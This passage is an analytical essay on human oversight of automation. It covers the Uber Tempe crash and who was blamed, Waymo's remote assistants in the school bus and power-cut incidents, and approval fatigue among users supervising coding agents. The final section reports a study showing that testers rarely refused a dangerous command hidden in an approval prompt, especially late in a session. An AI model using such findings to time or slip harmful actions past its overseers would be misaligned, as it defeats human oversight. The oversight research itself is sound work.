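That estimate may be too optimistic for a safety driver. Visual Expert's analysis of the case objects that the police reconstruction ignored how much worse people perform when they supervise a self-driving car than when they drive. An ordinary driver brakes on seeing someone in the road, but a safety driver first has to decide that the car won't brake, and Uber expected its operators to step in only when a collision was imminent. Waiting for the car to react would use up part of the 1.9 seconds. A safety driver who was watching the road would still have had some chance of avoiding the collision, but Vasquez looked up too late.

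### What Uber left to one person

While the software drove, Vasquez had to watch both the road and the software's behaviour. Uber's procedures told her to keep her hands just above the wheel and her foot just above the brake pedal, to take over in an emergency, and to report unusual events on a tablet in the middle of the dashboard. She could take over easily, because the software switched off as soon as she braked, steered, accelerated or pushed down a red knob. She had what Sterz and colleagues call causal power, and she could have got the knowledge she needed by looking through the windscreen.

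#### The car's own brakes

The Volvo came from the factory with a system that could detect pedestrians and cyclists, warn the driver of a collision, and brake if the driver did nothing. Uber had arranged for this system to switch off whenever Uber's software was driving. According to Volvo and Uber, the two systems' radars used the same frequencies and could interfere with each other, and the car's brake module had no way to resolve conflicting commands.

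Volvo later simulated the crash with 20 variations of Herzberg's walk. With the factory system on and no response from the driver, the car missed her in 17 of them and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three. The simulation assumed perfect sensors, and Volvo had a stake in the result. But Thatcham Research, a British organisation, re-created the crash on a closed course with a dummy pushing a bicycle, and a standard car of the same model either stopped short of the dummy or hit it at a much lower speed.

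The technical conflict was real, but Uber had solved it by the time it resumed testing nine months after the crash. It changed the frequency of its own radars and worked with Volvo on rules for which braking command should take priority. At the time of the crash, Uber was relying on Vasquez in place of the system it had switched off.

#### From two people to one

When Vasquez began her training in 2017, each test car carried two people. One sat behind the wheel and watched the road. The other, whom Uber called an event tagger, sat in the passenger seat with a laptop and recorded anything unusual. In September and October of that year, Uber gave both jobs to the person behind the wheel. A new tablet had made recording simpler, and the company could run more cars with one person in each. Fortune (2019) notes that other developers, such as General Motors' subsidiary Cruise, put two people in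 each car.

The NTSB found that removing the second operator took away a safeguard. A second person might have spotted Herzberg, and their presence would have reminded the driver of her duties. The remaining operator also had more to do, since she now had to look away from the road to use the tablet. This extra task probably made no difference on the night of the crash, because Vasquez did not touch the tablet in the last 19 minutes. The absence of a colleague probably did matter, because she is unlikely to have streamed a television show for 39 minutes beside someone whose job was also to watch the road.

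Uber also relied on operators to report each other's violations, but an operator working alone has no one beside her to report her. The cars had inward-facing cameras, but supervisors seldom watched the recordings, and usually only after someone had reported a problem. Between April 2017 and February 2018 they caught 18 operators using phones, retrained nine and dismissed nine. Uber should have recognized from these cases that phone use was a recurring problem. Investigators found no sign that anyone had reviewed video of Vasquez before the crash. She had a clean disciplinary record and had received a performance reward for the last quarter of 2017.

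When Uber resumed testing, it made two changes that in effect gave the safety driver an overseer. It put two people in each car again, and it installed a camera that sounds a chime when the driver looks away for several seconds and sends a report to a supervisor.

### Complacency and the vigilance decrement

While the car was moving on public roads, Vasquez spent 34% of the time, or nearly eleven minutes, looking down towards the bottom of the centre console. Her longest look lasted 26.5 seconds, and she looked down 23 times in the last three minutes. The NTSB calls this prolonged distraction "a typical effect of automation complacency".

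People grow more complacent as a system keeps working well. The safety driver had completed the same route 73 times with the software driving, and Uber's fleet had covered it about 50,000 times. Bruce Landsberg, the NTSB's vice chairman, called the company complacent too, and thought it had removed the second person from the car partly because everything was going so well. Safety monitors in Tesla's robotaxis face the same risk, as do users who approve one request after another from a coding agent.

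The vigilance decrement is a separate effect in which a person's ability to detect rare events drops over a single period of watching, even if they don't particularly trust the system. In a simulator experiment, people who spent 40 minutes watching for hazards in a partially automated car detected fewer of them as time passed. They also reported high workload and stress, which suggests that watching a car drive itself is tiring as well as dull.

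The timing of Vasquez's inattention doesn't fit the decrement well, even though she had been on public roads for about as long as those volunteers. Her account began streaming the show at 9:16 p.m., a few minutes before the car reached a public road, and her longest look away came on the first lap, about 23 minutes before the crash, so she did not start out watchful and slowly tire. Complacency built up over earlier shifts is more plausible, although it cannot be distinguished from an ordinary decision to break the rules.

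#### Bainbridge's argument

Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, had explained 35 years earlier why a job like this one tends to go wrong. Her subject was industrial plants, and her thesis was that automating them can expand the problems with human operators instead of eliminating them. The argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Designers regard the human operator as unreliable, so they automate as much of the work as they can.
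2. They leave the operator with the tasks they could not work out how to automate. These include noticing when the automation fails and taking over when it does.
3. People are bad at watching something on which very little happens. Even a motivated person cannot keep it up for much more than half an hour.
4. Operators who seldom do the work by hand lose practice at it, yet they have to take over when conditions are abnormal and skill matters most.
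5. The more advanced the automation is, therefore, the more may depend on the person, and the worse placed that person is to help.

Uber's emergency rules follow the second step closely. The software handled routine driving and mild hazards. If a hazard required harder braking than its limits allowed, the software waited one second and relied on Vasquez to respond. She got no warning and had almost nothing to do for most of the trip. The fourth step fits less well, because she had driven for years and only needed to press a pedal.

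If the third step of Bainbridge's argument is right, telling operators to pay attention will not be enough, and a designer has to give them something to do, warn them early or rotate them often. Before the crash, Uber let operators drive for up to ten hours a day and required a break only after 4.5 hours. Afterward, it cut time in the driver's seat to four hours per shift, with a break after two.

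#### An experiment on reliable automation

Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993) tested whether reliable automation makes people miss its failures. Volunteers used a simple flight simulation in four 30-minute sessions. They kept a target centred with a joystick and managed fuel by hand, while an automatic system monitored the engine gauges and corrected faults. When the system missed a fault, the volunteers were supposed to notice and correct it.

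For some volunteers, the system caught a constant share of faults, either 87.5% or 56.25%. For others, the share alternated between these two levels every ten minutes. The first group detected about 33% of the automation's failures, and the second about 82%. The gap appeared after about 20 minutes. Both groups had the same gauges and instructions, so the difference came from how predictable the automation was.

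In another experiment, the volunteers had no joystick or fuel to manage and only watched the gauges. They detected failures very efficiently, whether or not the reliability varied. Complacency in this study therefore depended on having other work that competed for attention.

This complicates the NTSB's explanation. A safety driver whose only task is to watch the road resembles the volunteers who did well, and the task that competed for Vasquez's attention was mostly one she had brought with her. But the volunteers faced frequent faults in short sessions with an experimenter nearby, and they hadn't sat through 73 uneventful laps alone at night. The experiment is good evidence that steady automation makes busy people monitor less well, but weaker evidence about people who are bored.

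### Who took the blame

The NTSB found that the probable cause was Vasquez's failure to monitor the road and the software, because her phone had distracted her throughout the trip. It said Uber contributed through poor risk assessment, ineffective oversight of its operators and inadequate measures against complacency. The other contributing factors it listed were Arizona's weak oversight of testing and Herzberg's decision to cross where she did, which the NTSB linked to methamphetamine in her blood. Visual Expert argues that this verdict contradicts the NTSB's own analysis, which stresses how poorly people monitor automation. There is a tension, but a lapse that is predictable in people generally can still be the immediate cause of one crash.

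The criminal cases were much more one-sided. The Maricopa County Attorney's office had worked with Uber before, so it passed the case to another county to avoid a conflict of interest. That county's attorney, Polk (2019), found "no basis for criminal liability for the Uber corporation" and returned the case. She gave no reasons in her short letter, but she warned that the video of the collision probably did not accurately show what a person in the driver's seat could have seen, and asked for an expert analysis.

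Maricopa County charged Vasquez with negligent homicide in September 2020. In July 2023 she pleaded guilty to endangerment, and the judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation. The offence was an undesignated felony, so a court could reclassify it as a misdemeanour if she completed her probation. Uber settled with Herzberg's family and closed its Arizona testing programme (Meyer, 2019). Neither the company nor any of its managers faced criminal charges.

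Elish (2019) offers a way to describe this outcome in *Moral Crumple Zones*. She studied several well-known accidents and their news coverage, and argued that people may wrongly assign responsibility to someone who had limited control over an automated system. She compares this person to the part of a car that crumples in a crash to protect the people inside. EPIC, an organisation for ethnographers, summarises the idea by saying that the moral crumple zone protects the technological system "at the expense of the nearest human operator".

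Vasquez was the nearest human, and she took all the blame in the criminal courts. Streetsblog USA's *Human Driver of ‘Driverless’ Car Charged in 2018 Ped Death* (2020) reports that when prosecutors charged her, street-safety advocates feared the law would hold only the person behind the wheel accountable, and not her employer or the car's makers. The official investigation fits Elish's account less well. The NTSB devoted much of its report to Uber's safety culture, and it made recommendations to Uber, Arizona, a national association of vehicle regulators and the federal regulator, none of which concerned Vasquez.

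The safety driver had "limited control" in the sense that she had no say in how the software treated pedestrians, its one-second suppression of braking, the disabled automatic emergency braking or the empty passenger seat. Her lawyer told the court that with only one employee in the car, a crash "was not a question of if but when". But she could stop the car at any moment, which was the control her job required. *Navigating Autonomous Vehicles Levels* asks whether it is reasonable to expect anyone to respond instantly in her situation. That isn't reasonable, but she had to respond instantly only because she had been looking away for the previous five seconds.

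The case for holding the safety driver responsible rests more on her choices than on her reaction time. The prosecutor said she had "one job and one job only", according to NHPR. She knew that Uber banned phones and could dismiss operators for using them. The True Story Award's *I'm the Operator* describes her driving out of the garage past a poster of a driver staring at a phone, with the words "It Can Wait". She had put her phone in the console about 15 minutes before the drive. Starting a television show before reaching the road is a decision, whereas it is hard to blame anyone for attention that drifts after half an hour on an empty road.

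Her lawyers disputed part of this, saying that the show was playing on her personal phone on the passenger seat while she looked at a work phone on her right knee, reading a messaging program that Uber's employees used. She had earlier told investigators that her personal phone was in her purse and that she had been using the tablet, which the tablet's data contradict. The bottom of the console was out of the camera's view, so the video does not show which screen she was looking at. If it was the work phone, Uber bears more of the blame, because the company's own messages would have been distracting her from the road.

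By either account, she looked away for five seconds while responsible for a car travelling at 44 mph, so a conviction for endangerment seems fair. Elish's concept is more convincing as a criticism of the blame stopping with her. Uber had caught 18 operators with their phones and had cameras in every car, yet it chose to rely on one person whom nobody was watching. No criminal court had to consider whether that was negligent.

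## Waymo's driverless taxis and their remote assistants

Waymo, a robotaxi company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, carries passengers in cars with nobody behind the wheel. Unlike Uber's test car in Tempe, a Waymo taxi has no dedicated person watching it. Staff on duty day and night, in offices that may be thousands of miles away, answer questions the cars send them. The industry calls this work remote assistance.

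Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) states that remote assistance "does not continuously monitor a vehicle or set of vehicles". A Waymo taxi therefore has no operator in the sense used here, although people are always working to support it.

### How a car gets advice

Waymo explained the process in a letter to Senator Edward Markey in February 2026. Suppose a taxi reaches a street where a delivery truck and traffic cones block the lane.

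1. The car's software finds the scene ambiguous and sends a request. It may do this even when it could carry on alone, because Waymo treats the extra opinion as a precaution.
2. Waymo's system gives the request to a free assistant who has passed the certification test for that type of question.
3. The assistant looks at the scene and replies, for instance by confirming that the lane is closed or by suggesting a path around the truck.
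4. Meanwhile the software stays in control of the car and keeps looking for its own answer. Waymo reports that it finds one before the assistant replies in the "vast majority" of cases.
5. If advice does arrive, the software compares it with what the sensors now detect, then follows it, delays it or rejects it. In one of Waymo's videos, a car holds back from a suggested path because a cyclist is about to ride into it.
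6. The assistant returns to a common pool and takes the next request, which may come from a different city.

Waymo says the average time from request to advice is "a matter of seconds", but gives no exact figure. Some requests are about things other than driving, such as whether a passenger has left the car or whether the seats are clean.

A separate group, the Event Response Team, handles collisions, talks to police and passengers, and arranges towing. Its members are Waymo's most experienced assistants, and all work in the United States. They don't watch the cars either, but an alert should reach them about a tenth of a second after a suspected collision. The car should pull over whether or not anyone confirms the crash.

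A human is briefly in the loop when a taxi stops and waits for an answer, but the software controls when this happens. If it is confident but wrong about a scene, it sends no request, and nobody in the office has a reason to look at that car. For these errors, an assistant has neither the knowledge nor the power that Sterz and colleagues require of an effective overseer.

### 43 cars per assistant

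In February 2026, Waymo had about 70 assistants on duty worldwide at any given time, including the Event Response Team. It had 3,000 vehicles and provided over 400,000 rides a week. From these figures we can work out how thinly the assistants are spread:

3,000 vehicles / 70 assistants = about 43 vehicles per assistant

70 assistants × 7 days × 24 hours × 60 minutes = 705,600 minutes a week

705,600 minutes / 400,000 rides = about 1.8 minutes per ride

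The 1.8 minutes is an upper limit because it leaves no time for breaks, waiting between requests, or cars driving without a passenger. The figure of 43 cars per assistant is also only an average. Requests go to whichever assistant is free, and some of the 3,000 cars are charging or parked at any moment. In these averages, an hour spent on a collision counts the same as an hour of five-second answers. Friday evenings are busier than early Tuesday mornings, and Waymo does not publish how it staffs either.

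The fleet has grown since then. *Waymo Plans To Have 20,000 Cars By The End Of 2027* (Stumpf, 2026) puts it at roughly 4,000 cars in October, with more than half a million paid rides a week. If Waymo still had 70 assistants on duty, there would be one for every 57 cars and at most 1.4 minutes of assistant time per ride. Waymo has probably hired more. It would need about 467 on duty at once to keep February's ratio with the planned 20,000 cars.

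The California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC), which licenses the state's robotaxi services, collects quarterly data that are a better guide to the workload. Hubbard (2026), in *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*, counts 161,824 stops in which Waymo's remote staff helped a car between July and September 2026. That is about four per 100 rides, or roughly one every 200 miles. Waymo told Markey that software improvements had "materially reduced" requests per mile over time, but the rate of these stops did not change between the second and third quarters.

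The 161,824 stops over the 92 days average about 73 an hour. If each took two minutes, three people could handle them all. Assistants presumably also handle requests from moving cars, cleaning checks and collisions. Still, 70 assistants look like plenty for an ordinary hour, but they might not be enough if hundreds of cars sent the same question at once.

### Why a remote person cannot be the emergency brake

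Imagine that an assistant did watch one car continuously and could brake it. The picture has to travel from the car to the office, the person has to react, and the command has to travel back. If *v* is the car's speed, *L* the one-way delay and *r* the person's reaction time, the distance the car covers before it starts to brake is:

d = v × (2L + r)

Waymo reports a median one-way delay of about 150 milliseconds for its American offices and 250 milliseconds for those abroad. At 30 mph, a car travels 44 feet per second. A reaction time of 1.5 seconds is reasonable for an alert person who does not expect the hazard.

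| One-way delay | Round trip | Distance during the round trip | Distance including 1.5 seconds to react |
|---|---|---|---|
| 150 ms | 0.3 seconds | 13 feet | 79 feet |
| 250 ms | 0.5 seconds | 22 feet | 88 feet |

Braking at 7 metres per second squared, the limit in Uber's software, would take another 42 feet. The car would need a total of about 121 feet to stop with an assistant in the United States and 130 feet with one abroad. In either case, it would hit a child who stepped out 100 feet ahead.

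Most of that distance comes from the person's reaction time, and moving the office from the Philippines to Michigan would save only nine feet. The total is also too low, since Waymo's assistants aren't watching when trouble starts. If a request takes five seconds to answer, a car going 30 mph travels 220 feet in that time.

Waymo accepts this and leaves all collision avoidance to the car. In Santa Monica, California, for example, a Waymo car travelling at 17 mph braked but still hit a student, who reported minor injuries. According to the NTSB, a remote assistant in Novi, Michigan, phoned the emergency services after the collision and later directed the car to the kerb.

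### The minimal risk condition

A driverless car may be unable to continue its trip because a sensor has failed, the connection has dropped or no remote assistant has responded to its request. With no safety driver to take over, the car has to reach a minimal risk condition by itself, which means a safe state such as a stop at the roadside.

Aurora, Motional and Waymo design their vehicles to reach a safe position without a person taking over. Interiano (2026) writes in *Aurora's Responses to Request for Information* that a driverless truck should carry out a safe manoeuvre, such as pulling off the freeway, if it gets no reply from remote staff. Motional's cars move to a safe position or stay in one, and the company may send someone in person if remote staff cannot solve the problem. Waymo's cars can keep driving without a connection until they find an appropriate place to pull over.

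The "minimal" risk that remains after a car stops depends on where it stops. A car at a kerb is harmless, but one in a traffic lane can cause a crash or hold up an ambulance. Waymo has built a tool for moving a car that has stopped in a lane beside the shoulder of a fast road. A member of the Event Response Team can prompt the car to move forward at 2 mph, with the steering at a fixed angle, until it is out of the lane. As of February 2026, staff had used the tool only in training.

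The minimal risk condition also depends on the car detecting that it needs one. In Tempe, Uber's software kept reclassifying what was in the road while the car continued at full speed.

### Markey's questions to seven companies

Senator Edward J. Markey, a Democrat from Massachusetts, wrote to seven companies in February 2026 to ask how they use remote staff. His office published his findings in *Remote Back Seat Operators* (2026). The table combines that report with the companies' replies.

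| Company | One-way delay | Where remote staff work | Can they drive the vehicle? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aurora | Not given | Texas, Pennsylvania | No |
| May Mobility | 100–140 ms; 500 ms at worst | Michigan | No |
| Motional | 300 ms to staff, 80 ms back | Nevada | No |
| Nuro | 200 ms | United States | No |
| Tesla | Not given | Texas, California | Yes, up to 10 mph |
| Waymo | 150 ms in the US, 250 ms abroad | Arizona, Michigan, the Philippines | No, apart from the unused 2 mph tool |
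| Zoox | 333 ms at worst | United States | No |

#### How often people help

All seven companies refused to reveal how often their staff intervene. Markey argues that cars that need frequent help are less autonomous than their makers claim. Waymo answered that the raw number of requests is "not material", because the car resolves most of them without help, and that competitors could learn from that number. May Mobility objected that companies count interventions differently, so a comparison could be misleading.

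Differences in counting are a good reason to publish definitions along with the numbers. Motional gave a partial answer, reporting that unusual stationary obstacles accounted for about 90% of its remote interactions in 2022 and about 6% now. This shows that its cars have become better at getting around obstacles, but without a total nobody can tell whether they request help less often overall. California's count of stops now gives the public a partial rate for Waymo, though only for one state.

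#### Overseas staff and driving licences

About half of Waymo's remote assistants work in the Philippines and hold Philippine driving licences. Markey calls this an unprecedented safety risk because traffic rules differ between countries. Waymo replied that it trains these assistants on local American road rules, tests their English, retrains them every six months and leaves the most complex emergencies to its American team. The other six companies keep their remote staff in the United States and require an American licence, though Motional exempts a few employees who cannot get one because of a disability.

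A licence test is a modest requirement and seems reasonable. There is little evidence so far that foreign staff make more mistakes than domestic staff, because Waymo has not published error rates for either group.

#### Delay and remote driving

Markey's report cites research suggesting that a delay of 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous, but notes that nobody has found the equivalent limit for remote assistance. The companies commonly answer that the car stays in control and will ignore outdated advice. A delay that short hardly matters when a stationary car is waiting to learn whether a road is closed, but it matters much more if the remote person is steering.

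Tesla is the only one of the seven whose staff may do that. Its remote operators can take control once every other measure has failed and the car is moving at 2 mph or less. The software then limits them to 10 mph. Tesla says this lets them move a car out of a bad position without waiting for someone to reach it. At 10 mph a car covers 26 feet in 1.8 seconds, which is far enough to hit a person walking behind it. Tesla told Markey that the system checks the connection quality first, but did not state the delay.

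When Tesla opened its robotaxi service in Austin in June 2025, it also put an employee in the front passenger seat. These safety monitors could stop the car but had no steering wheel. They were operators in the full sense, each watching one car through the same long, uneventful hours as Uber's safety drivers, with fewer controls. In its letter, Tesla did not mention them and described the Austin service as "fully autonomous" since June 2025. Markey's report sensibly argues that remote assistance needs stricter standards once nobody is in the car as a backup.

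### The school bus in Austin

Every company assured Markey that its cars would reject dangerous advice. A case in Austin, Texas, casts doubt on these assurances. The NTSB gives a preliminary account in *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026).

Shortly before 8 a.m. on 12 January 2026, an empty Waymo car approached a school bus picking up children on the other side of an undivided road. The bus had its red lights flashing and both stop arms out. Texas law requires traffic in both directions to stop, and the Waymo was the first vehicle to stop. Three cars then passed the bus in the lane beside it.

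The Waymo sent a remote assistant the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" Another car went past. The assistant, in Novi, Michigan, replied "No", and the Waymo drove past the bus while its stop arms were still out. A car behind followed it, and nobody was hurt.

The software had acted correctly until it received the assistant's advice. Waymo's safeguard works when the car can check advice against its own sensors, as in the video, where they detect the cyclist whatever the assistant proposes. Here the software had asked a factual question because its own answer was uncertain, so it had little basis for rejecting the assistant's "No". Treating a possible school bus as a real one until it drove off would have been slower but safer.

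Markey's report raises the possibility that the assistant lacked an American licence or saw an outdated picture. Lacking a licence is possible but less likely for someone working in Michigan. An outdated picture would explain little, because the stop arms were still out when the car drove off. The NTSB has not yet said why the assistant gave that answer. The assistant may have misread the image or hurried, as Waymo measures its assistants' handling time as well as their accuracy.

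This was one of many such incidents, and remote advice may not have played a part in the others. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal car-safety regulator, opened its inquiry after a media report of a case in Atlanta in September 2025, according to its *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus*. The Star's *NTSB says Waymo robotaxis illegally passed stopped school buses in new incidents* (2026) reports that by December, Texas officials had counted at least 19 illegal passings since the start of the school year. Waymo then recalled 3,067 vehicles for a software update.

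The January case came a month after the recall. Talk1370's *NTSB investigating another event involving a Waymo vehicle* reports another case on 25 March. Philip Koopman, a Carnegie Mellon University engineer who studies self-driving car safety, expects the NTSB's final report to take 12 to 24 months (Koopman, in *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*).

### The San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electricity substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco and disabled traffic lights. Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but sometimes request a remote assistant's confirmation that it is safe to go.

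Waymo attributes the gridlock that followed mainly to the size of the outage and the number of dark traffic lights. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) states that its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but that the outage caused "a concentrated spike" in requests. Waymo acknowledges that the resulting backlog left some cars waiting so long for a reply that they added to the congestion. It eventually suspended the service and ordered the fleet to pull over.

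The extent of the disruption is less certain. The San Francisco County Transportation Authority (SFCTA) reports over 1,500 stalled Waymo robotaxis, which would be more than half of the 3,000 cars Waymo had in all its cities two months later. The figure may count stops instead of cars, since one car can stall several times, but SFCTA does not explain how it counted.

SFCTA reports that people had to retrieve at least 63 Waymo cars by hand, and the city's emergency crews moved at least two of them. Waymo cars also delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, including the one at the substation.

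A queue can form quickly, as a hypothetical example shows. Suppose 800 cars each ask for help with a doubtful signal every ten minutes, and each request takes an assistant one minute. The cars would send 80 requests a minute. Seventy assistants working only on this city could answer 70 of them, so the queue would grow by 10 a minute and reach 600 after an hour. Actual demand could rise as the queue grows, because each stalled car also blocks others.

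Waymo has not released the number of requests, the waiting times or the number of assistants on duty that day. At a hearing in March 2026, its representatives declined to tell the city's supervisors the ratio of remote staff to cars. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) adds that the outage knocked out mobile phone networks, so some cars may have failed to reach an assistant.

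According to the analysis at Stanford CIS, a research centre on law and technology, some robotaxis were blocking others. An assistant who helps one car at a time may be unable to clear a jam if the cars must move in a particular order.

Koopman told Fortune (2025) that the cars' software did not seem to have failed and called the episode an "operational management failure". That fits Waymo's explanation that it added the confirmation requests as a precaution early in its deployment, when the fleet was smaller. The minimal risk condition, in which a car stops and waits, had also become much less useful, because hundreds of cars stopped in the same district can close the streets, while a single one is only a nuisance. In Insurance Journal's *Waymo's San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025), Koopman argues that regulators should now demand proof that the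 cars can handle an earthquake.

Waymo's main remedy is to give the cars information about outages so that they can cross junctions more decisively when the traffic lights are out. It has also given the dispatchers on its emergency hotline more training and begun to rank problems by urgency. If the cars send fewer requests to remote assistants, the queue will be shorter, but people will also check fewer of the cars' decisions.

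### The crash record as a case for having no driver

Waymo defends leaving the driver's seat empty by arguing that people drive worse than its cars. It told Markey that over its first 127 million fully autonomous miles, its cars had 90% fewer crashes involving serious injury or worse than human drivers in the same areas. If that is right, a person who could override the car might cause more crashes than they prevented. The Tempe crash also suggests that a bored employee behind the wheel would protect people less than one might hope.

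Waymo made this comparison itself. The German certification company TÜV SÜD audited its remote assistance programme in 2025, but the audit covered training and working practices, not the crash statistics. Futurism's *Here's How Many Remote Operators Waymo Has Per Self-Driving Taxi* notes that critics accuse the company of choosing favourable data. Waymo's 127 million miles are also too few to show much about deaths. Human drivers would average only one or two deaths over that distance, since about 40,000 people die on American roads each year over more than 3 trillion miles of driving.

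California's data offer a partial check, although they too come from Waymo's reports. Hubbard finds 201 collisions in the third quarter of 2026, down from 291 in the second, even though the cars drove 18% further. The rate of 6.0 per million miles was the lowest in the seven quarters for which the CPUC has published comparable figures, which suggests that the cars are improving. The rate includes any contact, however slight, whereas people seldom report a scraped bumper, so it does not show whether Waymo's cars are safer than human drivers.

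David Zipper, a journalist quoted by Streetsblog NYC (2026), objects to judging robotaxis by their safety per mile. He argues that total crashes could rise even as each mile becomes safer, if robotaxis lead people to travel more by car or give up public transport. Hubbard's figures give this some support, since 47.9% of Waymo's miles in California that quarter were driven without a rider.

The injury record is a strong reason not to put a safety driver back in every car, but a weaker reason to be content with the remote staff. Crash rates don't count the delayed ambulance or the children at the bus stop, because neither case involved a collision.

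### New rules for robotaxis

The United States has no federal standard for remote assistance, while German and British law assign responsibility for overseeing driverless vehicles. The proposed SELF DRIVE Act would require federal safety standards by September 2027 and override state rules. Members of the House Energy and Commerce Committee advanced it 12 to 11 in February 2026, according to Fox News' *Congress moves to set national rules for self-driving cars, overriding states*.

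States have acted in the meantime. California has training requirements for remote staff and rules on how robotaxis must respond to emergency crews, and Texas has a new law, covered in ABC13 Houston's *New state law aims to create safety guidelines for autonomous vehicles* (2026). In July, Representative Kevin Mullin of California introduced a federal bill on the problem San Francisco's firefighters had faced. According to *San Mateo Congressman Introduces Federal Bill Regulating Robotaxis During Emergencies* (Maxwell, 2026), the bill would set standard procedures for robotaxis that encounter emergency crews at fires, crashes and road closures.

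In March, Markey asked NHTSA to investigate the industry's use of remote staff and promised a bill, which he does not appear to have introduced yet. The bill would regulate where the staff work, how long signals take to reach them, what qualifications they need and what companies must report (Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, 2026). His office does not list a minimum ratio of assistants to cars, which might have done more to shorten the queue in San Francisco than any limit on signal delay.

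## Coding agents and the users who supervise them

Coding agents, such as Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, are language models that search through a software project, edit its files and run commands on a computer. When a Waymo taxi's software is unsure, it asks paid staff for advice, but when a coding agent stops to ask, the person who answers is usually the user who set the task. Most of these users are programmers, who can read what the agent writes. That should make them good overseers, but they are also the people who most want the job finished.

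### Approval prompts and auto-approve

Suppose a programmer asks Claude Code to fix a bug in an online shop's checkout. The agent reads the code and proposes to change a file. Under most users' default settings until August 2026, it then stops and shows an approval prompt, a request to let the next action go ahead. She can allow the change, refuse it, or tell the software not to ask again about actions of that kind. Before the agent runs a command to test the fix, it shows her another prompt.

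While the prompts are on, she is in the loop for each of these actions. She can also interrupt the agent while it works, for instance to point out that it is editing the wrong file. If she switches to auto-approve, the prompts stop, and interrupting becomes her main way to control the agent. She is then on the loop while she watches the screen, but the agent has no operator if she goes to lunch.

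Users accept 93% of permission prompts according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, and 97% according to its *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Most prompts concern routine commands, so a careful reader would approve most of them too. But users reject 39% of the plans that Claude presents for approval. A plan is probably easier to disagree with because it describes the work in terms the programmer was already using, whereas a prompt may show one long command out of dozens.

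Anthropic found that 62% of users had turned off permission checks at some point or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, the typed instructions that can do almost anything on a computer. A quarter of interactive sessions start with the checks off. Prompting users too often can therefore leave them with less protection than prompting them rarely.

### The arithmetic of approval fatigue

People who answer many approval prompts tend to stop paying close attention to them, which Anthropic calls approval fatigue. It resembles automation complacency in safety drivers, except that the person must keep responding to prompts.

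Suppose the programmer takes 10 seconds to read each prompt, and one action in 1,000 is harmful:

1,000 prompts × 10 seconds = 10,000 seconds = about 2.8 hours

If one in 1,000 of an agent's actions is harmful, the user spends 2.8 hours reading prompts for each harmful action, and should approve the other 999. If a better agent makes a harmful mistake only once in 10,000 actions, the time rises to 28 hours. Saunders and colleagues found the same problem in Pong, where an agent that had learned to behave well took far longer to supervise than a beginner.

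This calculation assumes that the user recognises the harmful action when it comes. To find out how often people do, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor. They did coding work in a test environment, knowing that they were being evaluated but not on what. Partway through each session, a clearly dangerous command replaced the text of one approval prompt, though approving it had no effect. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused. The refusal rate was about 17% when the command appeared early in a session and about 5% when it appeared after 50 or more prompts.

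Dividing 2.8 hours by these rates gives the reading time for each harmful action that the person actually stops:

| Share of harmful actions the person catches | Reading time per harmful action stopped |
|---|---|
| 100% | 2.8 hours |
| 17% (early in a session) | 16 hours |
| 13.6% (average) | 20 hours |
| 5% (after 50 or more prompts) | 56 hours |

A programmer protecting her own company's database would presumably do better than the testers, who had nothing to lose. The fall within a session is more worrying because low stakes alone don't explain it; the stakes were just as low at the start. However, the testers who completed 50 prompts may have clicked faster from the start.

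### Anthropic's study of autonomy in use

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) examined how much freedom people give agents outside the laboratory. The researchers could follow whole sessions in Claude Code, Anthropic's own product. They also sampled 998,481 tool calls from the public API, through which other companies' software uses Claude. A tool call is a single request by the model to do something, such as run a command or send an email.

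Privacy rules prevented the researchers from inspecting the underlying data by hand, so Claude classified it, judging, for example, how complex a task was, whether a person was involved, and whether anyone could undo the action. The researchers checked Claude's judgements against internal data where they could.

Within Claude Code, people supervised differently as they gained experience:

| | Newer users | Experienced users |
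|---|---|---|
| Sessions with full auto-approve | about 20% (fewer than 50 sessions) | over 40% (by 750 sessions) |
| Turns that the user interrupts | 5% (around 10 sessions) | about 9% |

A turn lasts from the moment Claude starts working until it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds. The longest turns, at the 99.9th percentile, grew from under 25 minutes in autumn 2025 to over 45 minutes in early January, then shortened somewhat.

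#### Do experienced users still watch?

Anthropic interprets the two trends to mean that, as users gain experience, they stop approving each action beforehand and instead let the agent run and step in when something goes wrong, which suggests "some form of active monitoring". It concludes that regulators should not require a person to approve every action. Anthropic has a commercial interest in that conclusion, because an agent that stops less often is more useful to customers, but the tester study suggests that the company may be right about approval prompts.

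The evidence for active monitoring is weaker. A new user who dislikes an action can reject it when asked for approval, but someone on auto-approve has to interrupt the agent, so interruptions would rise with auto-approve even if people watched no more closely. Anthropic acknowledges that experienced users may also attempt harder jobs that need more of their input.

Users also interrupt agents for different reasons. Claude classified a sample of 500,000 interruptions and attributed 32% to users supplying missing technical context or corrections. In another 17%, the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, which a person can notice without reading any of its work. In 7%, users had received enough help to continue on their own.

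The users with 750 sessions are also unusual. The auto-approve figures cover people who signed up after 19 September 2025, so anyone who reached 750 sessions by publication had averaged about five a day. People who had a bad experience with auto-approve may have quit long before that. Because the two trends are separate averages, they don't show whether the people who auto-approve are the ones who interrupt.

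Inside Anthropic, human interventions per session fell from an average of 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December 2025, while Claude's success rate on the hardest tasks doubled. People step in less when the agent makes fewer mistakes, so intervention counts are a poor measure of attention. The increase from 5% to 9% shows that some experienced users are paying attention some of the time. A better measure would be the share of harmful actions in auto-approved sessions that users stopped in time.

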